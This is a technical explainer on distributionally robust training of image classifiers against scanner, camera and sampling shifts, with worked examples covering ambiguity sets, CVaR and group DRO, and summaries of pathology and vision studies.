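# Distributionally robust training of image classifiers against shifts caused by sensors and sampling

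## Measurement shift and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a statistical model when it is uncertain exactly what data the model will be used on. Ordinary training minimises the average error on a collection of examples, whereas DRO minimises the average error under the worst of many candidate distributions, all of which resemble the training data in some chosen sense. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO has since spread to machine learning, where its uses include training image classifiers, programs (today nearly always neural networks) that assign labels to pictures. Classifiers often do worse when the pictures come from a different camera or scanner than the training pictures did, and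 DRO offers a way to prepare for such a change.

The small pathology dataset Atypia14 isolates the effect of changing scanners. It holds patches of breast-cancer tissue in three grades, according to how abnormal the cell nuclei look. Each patch was scanned twice, once with an Aperio scanner and once with a Hamamatsu, so the tissue and its grade are the same in both images. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the Aperio images and tested them on the Hamamatsu images. On one grade, a Swin transformer (a common type of image network) using colour images had an F1 of 0.14. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The same network scored 0.45 on that grade when the team first converted the images to grey with its own method. On images from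 a single source, the best grey versions and the colour version performed about equally, so the colour difference between scanners seems to explain much of the poor performance. The test set has only 120 patches across the three grades, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

### What changes and what stays the same

Write an image as

x = M(s, φ) + ε

where s is the scene (here, the piece of tissue), φ stands for the nuisance parameters, ε is random noise, and M is the process that turns a scene into a stored picture. The label y depends on s alone. Nuisance parameters are the settings that alter the picture and leave its label untouched. For a camera, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists ISO, shutter speed and aperture, each of which governs brightness and brings a side effect with it: noise, motion blur or a shallow depth of field. For an MRI scanner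 they include the echo time and the flip angle.

The list of what belongs to φ tends to be longer than people expect. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed prints of the same 20 ImageNet pictures in four setups that differed only in print size and zoom. Under the camera's automatic exposure, accuracy averaged over 12 classifier configurations ranged from 53.9% to 87.6% across the four setups. Print size therefore belongs to φ in a benchmark of camera settings, even though few people would think of it as a camera setting.

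Researchers have written the same model in other letters. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a medical image as an imperfect measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly, and they let the measurement vary from one domain to the next. Spelled out as a distribution over images and labels, the model reads

P(x, y) = ∫∫ p(x | s, φ) p(φ | s) p(y | s) p(s) ds dφ

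and one can sort the ways in which deployment data differ from training data by asking which factor moved.

*Measurement shift* is a change in p(φ | s), such as new settings, or in p(x | s, φ), such as a new device with a different M. The scenes and their labels stay the same. *Sampling shift* is a change in p(s), that is, in which patients, sites or groups are recorded and how often. Choosing what to record is also part of the measurement process, along with the optics, sensor and software, but sampling shift has a separate name because it does not change how each scene is imaged and because different remedies work for it. The two types can overlap. A laboratory that discards blurry scans is changing its sample, but as Castro and colleagues point out, selection on image quality acts much like a change of equipment.

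A change in the labelling rule changes p(y | s). For example, two hospitals may grade the same tissue on slightly different scales. Correcting the images cannot help in that case, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again. To test the assumption that y depends on s alone, they ask whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, but it might well change an outline that a radiologist draws on the scan. A blurrier scanner can then change the label along with the image.

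An adversarial perturbation does not normally change any of these factors. An attacker takes a finished image x, studies the classifier, and adds a small change δ that raises the loss on that image. A new scanner's settings do not depend on the classifier, and they affect every slide it scans. The resulting change can be far larger than an attacker would risk (every pixel may take on a different tint) but much less harmful per unit of change, because it was not chosen to raise the loss.

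In practice, several factors often change at once. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) used seven public radiology datasets to train networks on scans from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers and test them on scans from another. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The average drop in AUC was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The largest drop was for a prostate tumour detector trained on Siemens scans, which fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on scans from other makers. A detector trained on the other makers' scans fell only from 0.692 to 0.657 on Siemens scans. But the scanners were used on different patients, so p(s) may have changed along with φ, and the results don't show how much of the drop was due to each.

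The correlation between scene and device can also mislead a network during training, which is why the formula uses p(φ | s) rather than p(φ). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each tissue-source code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour slides, belongs to one institution and one cancer type. A network can therefore score well by recognising the institution.

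Scanning the same slides on different scanners rules out patient differences as the cause of a change in performance, and such studies do not always find harm. In *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, a tool that predicts a molecular feature of colorectal tumours reached an AUC of 0.88 on both of two scanners. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study of identical slides in which AUC barely changed between scanners but calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, did change. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Training losses usually depend on confidence as well, so a measurement shift can raise the loss without changing the ranking.

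### Minimising the worst case

Let θ stand for the weights of the network, ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on one labelled image, and P̂ for the training data, taken as a distribution with equal weight on every example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, solves

min_θ E_P̂[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

DRO solves

min_θ sup_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The set U is the *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions over which the method takes the worst case ("sup" is, for practical purposes, the maximum). Most versions in machine learning build U as a ball,

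U = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ},

where D is some measure of the difference between two distributions. P̂ sits at the centre, as the *nominal distribution*, and ρ is the *radius*. If D is zero only for identical distributions, a radius of zero leaves P̂ alone in the set, and DRO turns back into ERM.

In a made-up example, U contains only two distributions, the images from scanner A and the images from scanner B, and the training data come from A. One network has an average loss of 0.05 on A and 0.90 on B. Another has 0.12 on A and 0.20 on B. ERM selects the first network because its loss on A is lower. DRO selects the second because its worst-case loss is 0.20 rather than 0.90. If the hospital never uses scanner B, selecting the second network increases the average loss by 0.07 with no benefit.

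The choice of D determines which changes fit within the radius. Some choices only allow the training images to be reweighted, which suits sampling shift. A Wasserstein distance measures how much the images themselves change, so a ball in that distance can contain images that none of the scanners used for the training data produced.

The attraction of all this for measurement shift lies in one line. Call the deployment distribution Q*. If Q* belongs to U, then

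E_Q*[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ≤ sup_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

and the inequality holds even though nobody knew Q* at the time of training. A hospital that will buy a scanner next year has no images from it now. Once the scanner is running, the images will arrive without verified labels, which makes poor performance hard to notice, as Castro and colleagues warn. A ceiling on the expected loss, fixed in advance, would be worth a good deal to whoever has to approve the classifier. (The ceiling concerns an average over the images, and a single patient's image can still have a much higher loss.)

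In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) make a serious case against preparing a network for shifts in advance. They argue that "there will always be unseen shifts", that no one can test beforehand whether training included enough variety, and that the error outside that variety can be arbitrarily high. They were discussing data augmentation and similar methods, but the argument applies equally to an ambiguity set. They prefer to adapt the network to unlabelled images from the new device once it is available. However, they chose their method's settings using labelled images from the new domain, which they acknowledge people rarely have. Their approach also requires someone to modify the network at every site, whereas DRO yields one fixed network that anyone can test once and then leave unchanged.

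### Where the shift enters a network

The term "measurement shift" comes from the same work by Eastwood and colleagues. A network computes features from an image and classifies those features. They call a shift a measurement shift if recovering the old features from the new images is enough to recover performance. Common corruptions, which are simulated degradations such as noise and blur, meet this definition, but a benchmark in which "desk chair" covers different kinds of object in the two domains does not.

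Their method stores a histogram of each feature's activations on the training data. When unlabelled images arrive from the new domain, it updates the network until their activations match the stored histograms, starting with the earliest layers and gradually unfreezing the later ones. They tested it on 13 synthetic shifts of a 47-class dataset of handwritten characters, using a five-layer convolutional network. Without adaptation, the network averaged 29.5% accuracy on the shifted characters, compared with 89.4% on clean ones. Accuracy on the shifted characters rose to 74.4% when all the layers were updated at once, and to 86.1% when they were unfrozen gradually.

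On one of the 13 shifts, called "crystals", they also examined which layers were affected. For units in each layer, they computed the divergence between the activations on clean characters and those on shifted ones, and found it was large in every layer. When they updated only the first layer, the activations in all the later layers matched the stored ones again. So the later layers had been working properly on bad input. Their training curves on other shifts roughly agree with this, since updating the first two blocks was enough for many of them.

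This result comes from one small network on a synthetic shift, and larger models may behave differently. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested pathology transformers on 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. At every depth, it measured whether a patch could be matched to the same patch from another scanner using the model's representations. In the unmodified model, matching became reliable only in the last few blocks. Fine-tuning made it reliable about eight blocks earlier, and the paper concludes that correcting this kind of shift requires deep adaptation. This measurement is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because neighbouring patches of tissue look almost identical, and early layers might fail to distinguish them even with a single scanner. Still, it would be unwise to assume that measurement shift is always located in the first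 layer.

A result on real hospital data supports the more modest claim that the information about the label survives. On CAMELYON17, where the task is to detect tumour in patches of tissue, Eastwood and colleagues report 99.3% accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data and an average of 55.8% at four others, barely better than chance. The average rose to 84.0% when the network rescaled its activations using means and variances computed from each new hospital's unlabelled images in place of the original values. The hospitals differ in staining and patients as well as scanners, so the shift is mixed, but the improvement shows that the new images contained most of the information the network needed.

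This is somewhat encouraging for worst-case training, because no choice of θ could help if a new device destroyed the information about y. However, the repairs that worked gave each new domain its own early layers or its own rescaling, while DRO has to find a single θ that works for every device in the set. These experiments do not show that such a θ exists without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

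### What would have to be true

Whether DRO protects a classifier from an unknown device depends on three conditions, and each of them is open to test.

The inequality above applies only if the real shift lies in the ambiguity set. A larger radius may not help if D assigns small values to the wrong changes. Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their training images and saw no improvement on the other manufacturers' scans. One plausible explanation is that scanners do not differ much in the kind of variation the noise added.

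The set U must also contain few other distributions on which the classifier does badly. The minimisation sacrifices accuracy on ordinary images to protect against the worst distribution in U, and if no camera or scanner could produce that distribution, the sacrifice has no benefit. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version of this problem in older ambiguity sets, which admitted every distribution with the right mean and variance, including many implausible ones.

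Finally, training has to reach the worst case. Computing the supremum requires a search over images, which for a deep network is a non-convex problem that an algorithm solves approximately. If the algorithm stops at a distribution milder than the worst one, the loss it reports is too low, and the loss on a deployment distribution inside U can exceed it. Poor accuracy on a new scanner is not enough to identify which of these conditions failed, so a fair trial of the method has to check them separately.

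## Describing what the measurement process changes

Judging whether an ambiguity set contains the real shift requires a description of that shift, so the first task is to write down what can change between the scene and the stored file. For each stage of the measurement process, it helps to know whether all images in a deployment share the effect or each image has its own, whether the stage adds something to the image or transforms it, whether software can undo the effect, and which spatial frequencies it affects. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so broad areas of colour have low frequencies and fine texture has high ones.

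### From the lens to the file

Shutter speed and aperture set how many photons reach each pixel, and ISO sets how much the camera amplifies the resulting signal. Doubling the exposure time doubles the photon count at every pixel. This change is easy to reverse until a pixel reaches the sensor's maximum, after which it records the same value however bright the scene is.

The lens spreads each point of light over neighbouring pixels. If the spread is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95% of its contrast, one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 2 pixels keeps less than 1%. Sharpening can amplify the remaining contrast, but it also amplifies the noise.

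For the noise, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, write the raw reading of a pixel as

D = K(I + N_p) + N_read + N_row + N_q

where I is the expected number of electrons that the light releases and K is the gain. N_p is photon noise, N_read comes from the electronics, N_row is an offset common to one row of pixels, and N_q is rounding error. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) uses essentially the same four noise terms. Only photon noise depends on the light. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

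A pixel that receives an average of 100 photons has noise with a standard deviation of 10. At a quarter of the exposure, it receives an average of 25 photons, with a standard deviation of 5. Applying a gain of 4 restores the original mean brightness of 100 but raises the standard deviation to 20, twice its original value.

Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, simulate underexposure by multiplying the stored pixel values by a factor such as 1/4. This makes the image dark enough but leaves out the extra noise of a real underexposed image. The pixel above would change from 100 ± 10 to 25 ± 2.5, and a gain of 4 would then restore the original apart from rounding.

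*Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) treats fixed-pattern noise, the offsets of individual pixels, as constant from frame to frame.

The details of a noise model can matter a good deal. Wei and colleagues trained denoising networks on synthetic noise and tested them on real photographs taken in very dim light, measuring peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. On the darkest images, networks trained with a simple Gaussian model of photon and read noise scored 32.26. Those trained with the full model scored 36.46, about the same as networks trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs (36.48). The largest single gain, 1.73 decibels, came from letting the average read noise differ between colour channels, which accounts for a colour cast that the usual picture of noise as random speckle leaves out.

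The sensor also samples the scene on a grid, and the grid cannot represent patterns finer than half a cycle per pixel. A fabric pattern with 0.7 cycles per pixel shows up as a false pattern with 0.3 cycles per pixel, an effect called aliasing. Software cannot reliably distinguish the false pattern from a real one.

Most colour sensors have a single colour filter over each pixel, so demosaicing software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. White balance then multiplies each colour channel by a constant, and a 3 × 3 matrix mixes the channels. A tone curve raises each value to a power such as 1/2.2, which stretches the dark values and makes the noise in shadows more visible. Finally, JPEG compression splits the image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the finest patterns most coarsely.

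| Stage | Shared or per image | Form | Reversible | Spatial frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Shared if manual, per image if automatic | Multiplication | Until pixels saturate or noise takes over | All equally |
| Lens blur | Shared for a fixed lens, per image for focus errors and motion | Weighted average of neighbours | Partly | Mostly high |
| Photon and read noise | Level shared at fixed settings, values new in every image | Additive, with the photon part depending on the signal | No | All |
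| Fixed-pattern noise | Shared | Additive | Yes, by subtraction | Mostly high |
| Sampling | Grid shared, false patterns depend on the scene | Folds high frequencies into low ones | No | Above half a cycle per pixel |
| Demosaicing | Shared | Interpolation | Partly | Mostly high |
| Colour and tone | Shared, except for automatic white balance | Multiplication, mixing and a curve | Until values clip | All, including the lowest |
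| Compression | Setting usually shared, error depends on the image | Rounding | No | Mostly high |

### A stained slide

The measurement process for a tissue slide starts with preparing the tissue. A laboratory cuts a thin section and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the section through a microscope lens.

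Stain absorbs light, and the fraction that passes through in each colour channel is roughly T = exp(−ac), where c is the amount of stain and a is how strongly it absorbs that colour. Doubling the amount of stain squares T, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. Taking the logarithm of T makes the effects of different stains additive, so software can correct the amount of each stain if it has good estimates of their colours. Staining changes both broad areas of colour and the contrast of fine structures. Slides that a laboratory stains together share much of the effect, but section thickness varies from slide to slide.

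A slide scanner affects the image much as a camera does, through its lamp, lens, sensor, colour processing and compression, which are common to every slide it scans. Rescanning a slide on another scanner separates the scanner's effect from the stain's, because the tissue and stain stay the same. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 matched sets of five patches, made by scanning 48 slides on five scanners, aligning the images and cutting ten regions from each slide. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) has a larger collection of 323 specimens from six scanners, one of which also scanned at a second magnification. Rescans can't show the effect of changing the staining protocol. Testing that requires neighbouring sections of tissue, which are similar but not identical.

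Some effects fall between shared and per-image. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used rescans to learn how a change of scanner shifts a network's embedding of a region (the list of numbers the network uses to represent it). They predicted the shift for one region from other regions of the same slide, which reduced the average distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. Regions from the same slide helped more than unrelated regions from the same scanner, so part of the scanner's effect seems to be specific to the slide, perhaps because stain and thickness influence how a scanner renders the tissue.

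### An explicit model of the processing

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, built a working model of a camera's image-processing software. They collected two kinds of raw sensor data, microscope images of white blood cells and drone photographs containing cars. The seven steps in their pipeline are black-level correction (which subtracts the sensor's constant offset), demosaicing, white balance, colour correction, sharpening, denoising and a tone curve. Combining three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods gave 12 pipelines. They trained a network on each pipeline's output and tested it on the output of all 12, always starting from the same kind of raw data.

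Average accuracy at classifying blood cells fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 under this change, although one configuration caused a marked drop. For finding cars, intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area) fell from 0.71 to 0.65. When the team instead applied common corruptions of medium severity to the finished images, accuracy fell to 0.55 and intersection over union to 0.49. The team left out corruptions such as fog and snow, which have no counterpart in the pipeline.

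Oala and colleagues argue that adding noise to a finished image can create a picture that no pipeline would produce from any raw reading, and that tests on such pictures can favour the wrong model. For blood cells, none of the three best training pipelines under changes of processing was among the three best under common corruptions. However, the 12 averages under changes of processing lay between 0.79 and 0.83, so chance may have decided much of the ranking. The gap between 0.80 and 0.55 also depends on how severe the corruptions were and on the team's choice of 12 sensible pipelines. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the lens and the sensor, and they did not include compression, so a new microscope could cause a drop much larger than 0.02.

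They also made a version in which every step is differentiable, so that they could search for harmful settings by following gradients. With V for the original images and Ṽ for the images under new settings θ̃, the search solves

min over θ̃ of λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y)

where L is the loss of a network that stays fixed and λ is the price of changing the pixels. The search adjusts one group of settings for the whole dataset, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack adjusts each image separately. For the blood cell classifier, the black level and the denoising filter were the riskiest settings, and the size of the pixel change was a poor guide to the damage.

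### How such shifts differ from an attack

The formulas of Oala and colleagues have 78 adjustable parameters in total, including 27 for demosaicing and 25 for denoising. A change of processing can only alter an image in ways these parameters allow, whereas an attacker can separately change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Noise also changes every pixel, but a few parameters describe its distribution.

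Sharing the settings across images limits the shift even more. For any range of settings φ,

sup_φ E[ℓ(θ; M(s, φ), y)] ≤ E[sup_φ ℓ(θ; M(s, φ), y)].

The left-hand side applies one setting to every image, while the right-hand side applies the worst setting for each image. If the first of two settings gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two images, and the second gives 0.9 and 0.1, then the worst shared setting has an average loss of 0.5. Choosing the worst setting separately for each image gives an average of 0.9, which no camera with fixed settings could produce. The right-hand side better describes automatic exposure or focus errors, but it is still pessimistic, because those errors are not chosen to maximize the classifier's loss.

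These shifts have few parameters but often change pixel values by a large amount. Halving the brightness moves a pixel from 128 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, and most people would still recognise the scene. The label usually stays correct under such changes, up to a limit that depends on the scene.

### Finding out which settings to expect

The easiest evidence to obtain is the metadata that cameras write into image files. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) distinguishes processing settings such as compression or sharpening, which anyone can change in an existing dataset, from acquisition settings such as aperture, which are fixed once the camera has taken the picture. Good records therefore matter more for acquisition settings, but they are often missing. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined 13 common vision datasets and found that only 3.3% of the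 images had shutter speed, aperture and ISO all recorded. The figure was 3.8% for ImageNet and 41.8% for COCO, a popular object-detection dataset. Medical files often keep more metadata because their standard format has fields for the scanner model and many of its settings.

Calibration targets can supply what the metadata lacks, provided that someone has access to the device. Wei and colleagues photographed evenly lit white paper to measure the gain. Because photon noise has a variance equal to its mean,

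Var(D) = K²I + Var(N_o) = K(KI) + Var(N_o),

where N_o is all the noise that does not depend on light. Plotting the variance against the average brightness KI gives a straight line with slope K. If patches with means of 200 and 400 had variances of 450 and 850, for example, K would be 2 and the other noise would have a variance of 50. The team then took pictures in a dark room with the lens cap on, which leaves only the other noise. Averaging each row of such a frame gives the row noise, and averaging each pixel over many frames gives the fixed pattern. The fitted values differed a lot between cameras, so one device's noise level is a poor guess for another's.

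Paired captures record the same scene under different settings, so they show how the settings affect a classifier, which neither of the other two sources of evidence does. Wei and colleagues photographed ten indoor scenes with four cameras, taking a well-exposed reference before and after the dark pictures to check that nothing had moved. Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 tabletop scenes under two light levels, with more than 700 combinations of camera settings. Many combinations give the same exposure, so pictures that look nearly alike can differ in noise or depth of field. The 23 image classifiers they tested did best within about two stops of good exposure, where a stop is a factor of two in light. Accuracy was lower on underexposed images than on overexposed ones.

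Paired captures can still include unintended changes, such as differences in print size, which Yuan and colleagues varied while reconstructing a published benchmark. On the benchmark's own photographs of the same 20 pictures, accuracy under automatic exposure was 28.4%, about half the accuracy on their closest reconstruction. Anyone who uses such pairs to estimate a shift needs to record the whole setup, including distance, lighting, focus and cropping.

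Unlabelled images can also reveal a change once a classifier is in use. Sun and Lampert record the distribution of a network's confidence at installation and compare it with that of later batches. A change common to the images in a batch moves the whole distribution, even when no single image looks suspicious. Their test reliably detected loss of focus, but on one large network it missed a halving of brightness. It also raised an alarm when the images showed new animal species, so an alarm alone cannot distinguish measurement shift from sampling shift.

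### When the image no longer shows the label

A range of settings also needs limits, and the photon example shows why. Suppose healthy tissue gives 100 photons per pixel and a lesion covering 100 pixels gives 90 per pixel. Averaging over the lesion reduces the noise from 10 to 1, so the lesion differs from healthy tissue by ten standard deviations. At a quarter of the exposure, it differs by five. At a hundredth, healthy tissue gives one photon per pixel, and the difference of 0.1 is only one standard deviation of the average. If half the images contain a lesion, the best possible rule for detecting it would be right only about 69% of the time, even given the lesion's position and the exact brightness of healthy tissue, and read noise would lower that further.

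A lesion of four pixels reaches the same point at a quarter of the exposure. The same setting can therefore preserve the label in one scene and hide it in another. A biopsy would still find the lesion, so p(y | s) has not changed, but the image no longer contains enough information to recover y. This happens with real cameras too. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* reports that some of its captures lost essential visual features and were of no practical use for prediction.

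Including such settings in an ambiguity set lowers accuracy on readable images, because no network can achieve a low loss on the unreadable ones, which tend to become the worst case. One way to set the limit is to show experts the same scenes at increasingly harsh settings and stop where they can no longer identify the label. The scenes have to include the smallest lesions the classifier is supposed to find. This test is conservative if a network can use faint signals that people miss.

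## Reweighting the training data for shifts in what gets sampled

The simplest ambiguity sets contain only reweightings of the training images, which is enough when a sampling shift changes only the proportions of different kinds of images. Suppose that scanner A supplied 90% of the training images and scanner B the other 10%, and that a classifier gets 5% of A's images wrong and 30% of B's. Its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The average rises to 17.5% at a hospital that uses the two scanners equally and to 30% at one that uses only B, although neither scanner has changed.

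### Weights on single images

A common way to measure such a change of proportions is an f-divergence,

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(q/p)]

where p and q are the densities of the training and deployment distributions and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio r = q/p is the weight that Q gives to an image. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Moving from shares of 90% and 10% to equal shares costs 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, using natural logarithms. Moving to scanner B alone costs log 10 ≈ 2.30, the most that any mix of the two can cost.

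With N training images, DRO over a ball of radius ρ solves

min_θ max_r (1/N) Σ r_i ℓ_i(θ), where r_i ≥ 0, (1/N) Σ r_i = 1 and (1/N) Σ f(r_i) ≤ ρ.

For the KL divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/γ), with γ set so that the divergence from the training distribution equals the radius. If γ = 1, an image with a loss of 3 gets about 18 times as much weight as one with a loss of 0.1. A larger radius means a smaller γ, which puts more weight on the worst images. Most published guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shrinking radius protects against overfitting to the sample but not against a real shift of fixed size.

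Another option is to cap every weight at 1/α. The worst case is then the average loss on the worst fraction α of the images, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR_α = min_β {β + (1/α) E[max(0, ℓ − β)]}.

The best β is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, so only images with losses above β affect the network's gradient. CVaR comes from finance. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a technical condition, every "coherent" measure of risk equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

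CVaR_α is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, mentions the practical advantage that this bound holds even if nobody recorded which images belong to the group. But the bound can be very loose. In the scanner example, α = 10% is enough to cover scanner B. The classifier's errors make up 7.5% of all images, so they all fit into the worst 10%, and the CVaR of the error is 75%, while scanner B's actual error is 30%.

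### When the worst case agrees with the average

The KL ball has the same problem. At a radius of 0.51, weighting images individually can raise the error to about 45% by counting each misclassified image 5.9 times and each correctly classified one 0.6 times. This is higher than the error on scanner B alone, because the weights can increase the share of misclassified images from both scanners.

That calculation used only the overall error of 7.5%, not the error on each scanner. A second classifier that misclassifies 9% of the images from each scanner would have a worst-case error of about 48% at the same radius, so DRO, like ERM, would rank it below the first. Yet if each scanner supplied an equal share of the images, the second classifier's error would be 9%, about half the first classifier's 17.5%.

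Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this holds in general. Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. Once a classifier's worst-case error reaches 1, every classifier with a higher ordinary error ties with it. For the 7.5% classifier, that happens at a KL radius of log(1/0.075) ≈ 2.59. Tuning a network by this worst-case error therefore leads to the same settings as tuning it by ordinary error.

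Networks train on a smoother surrogate for the zero-one loss, such as cross-entropy, because the zero-one loss gives no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues have two results for such surrogates. One is that DRO has a solution whose predictions match those of the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution, which has the lowest achievable error on that distribution. This result assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any measurable function, a differentiable f, and a surrogate from a family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses.

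The other result holds for limited data and any parametrised model with suitable gradients, including a deep network, but only if the model has a single real-valued output, as in two-class problems. Under these conditions, any stationary point of the DRO objective (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, so it gives more influence to outliers such as mislabelled images, without necessarily making the classifier's decisions more robust.

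How worrying this is depends on the task. If every image had one right label and the network could learn any rule, the best classifier for the training distribution would make no errors under any reweighting of it, and DRO could do no better. Real networks learn from limited data, so they have to trade errors on some images against errors on others, and weighting individual images helps little with that choice.

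### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the freedom of the weights, and their remedy is to give every image in a group the same weight. They assume that each image belongs to a latent category z, that p(x, y | z) stays the same, and that only the shares p(z) change. The user has to supply the groups, which might be classes, subtypes of a disease, or the times and places of collection. With f(r) = (r − 1)² and a radius that is not too large, the worst-case risk is

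R + √ρ · √(Σ_z p(z)(R_z − R)²)

where R is the overall risk and R_z is the risk in group z. The second root measures how unequal the groups are.

For the first classifier in the example, this root happens to equal 7.5 percentage points, so the worst case is 7.5% × (1 + √ρ). An equal mix of the two scanners lies at ρ = 16/9, which gives the 17.5% calculated earlier, and scanner B alone lies at ρ = 9, which gives 30%. The second classifier has the same error rate on both scanners, so its worst case is 9% at every radius. It becomes the better choice once ρ exceeds 0.04.

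Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets. In one test, they merged the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST into two and kept the original digits as groups. Under the worst reweighting of the digits within a KL radius of 0.5, the test error was 22.6% for ERM, 23.2% for DRO with weights on single images and 19.9% for DRO with weights on groups. However, DRO with weights on groups had an ordinary error of 17.3%, compared with 13.3% for ERM. They also used the same groups and radius for training and testing, so they did not examine whether real shifts take this form.

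### Group DRO

Group DRO drops the radius altogether and admits every mixture of the groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so the objective simplifies to

min_θ max_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

In the scanner example, the quantity to minimise is scanner B's 30%. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical reason for ignoring the training shares. It groups patients by the combination of tests they had, and each group's share reflects how often doctors ordered that combination, which may change as clinical practice does.

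Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that scales to large networks. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training image from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that image and η_q is a step size.
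3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's loss for that image, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose scanners A and B start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.05 and 0.30 respectively, and η_q = 0.01. After 1,000 draws from each scanner, the ratio of B's weight to A's is exp(0.01 × 1,000 × 0.25) ≈ 12, so B has 92% of the weight. In real training, B's loss would fall as its weight grew, and the weights would stop moving apart once the losses were equal.

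In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of images instead of single ones. They found an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Their proof that it converges requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. The method requires a group label for each image during training but not afterwards.

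### Networks that fit every training image

Group DRO can fail when the network fits its training data perfectly. If the loss is close to zero on every training image, it is also close to zero in the worst group, so the ERM solution is nearly optimal for group DRO. Reweighting then has little effect because the group weight q_g multiplies a gradient that is close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-50, a standard image network. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The other, CelebA, contains 162,770 training photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and groups defined by hair colour and gender. The smallest group has 1,387 blond men. When the team trained to convergence with the usual settings on CelebA, both ERM and group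 DRO classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. Both then had a test accuracy of 41.1% in the worst group. (On Waterbirds, group DRO kept some advantage, with 76.9% against 60.0%.)

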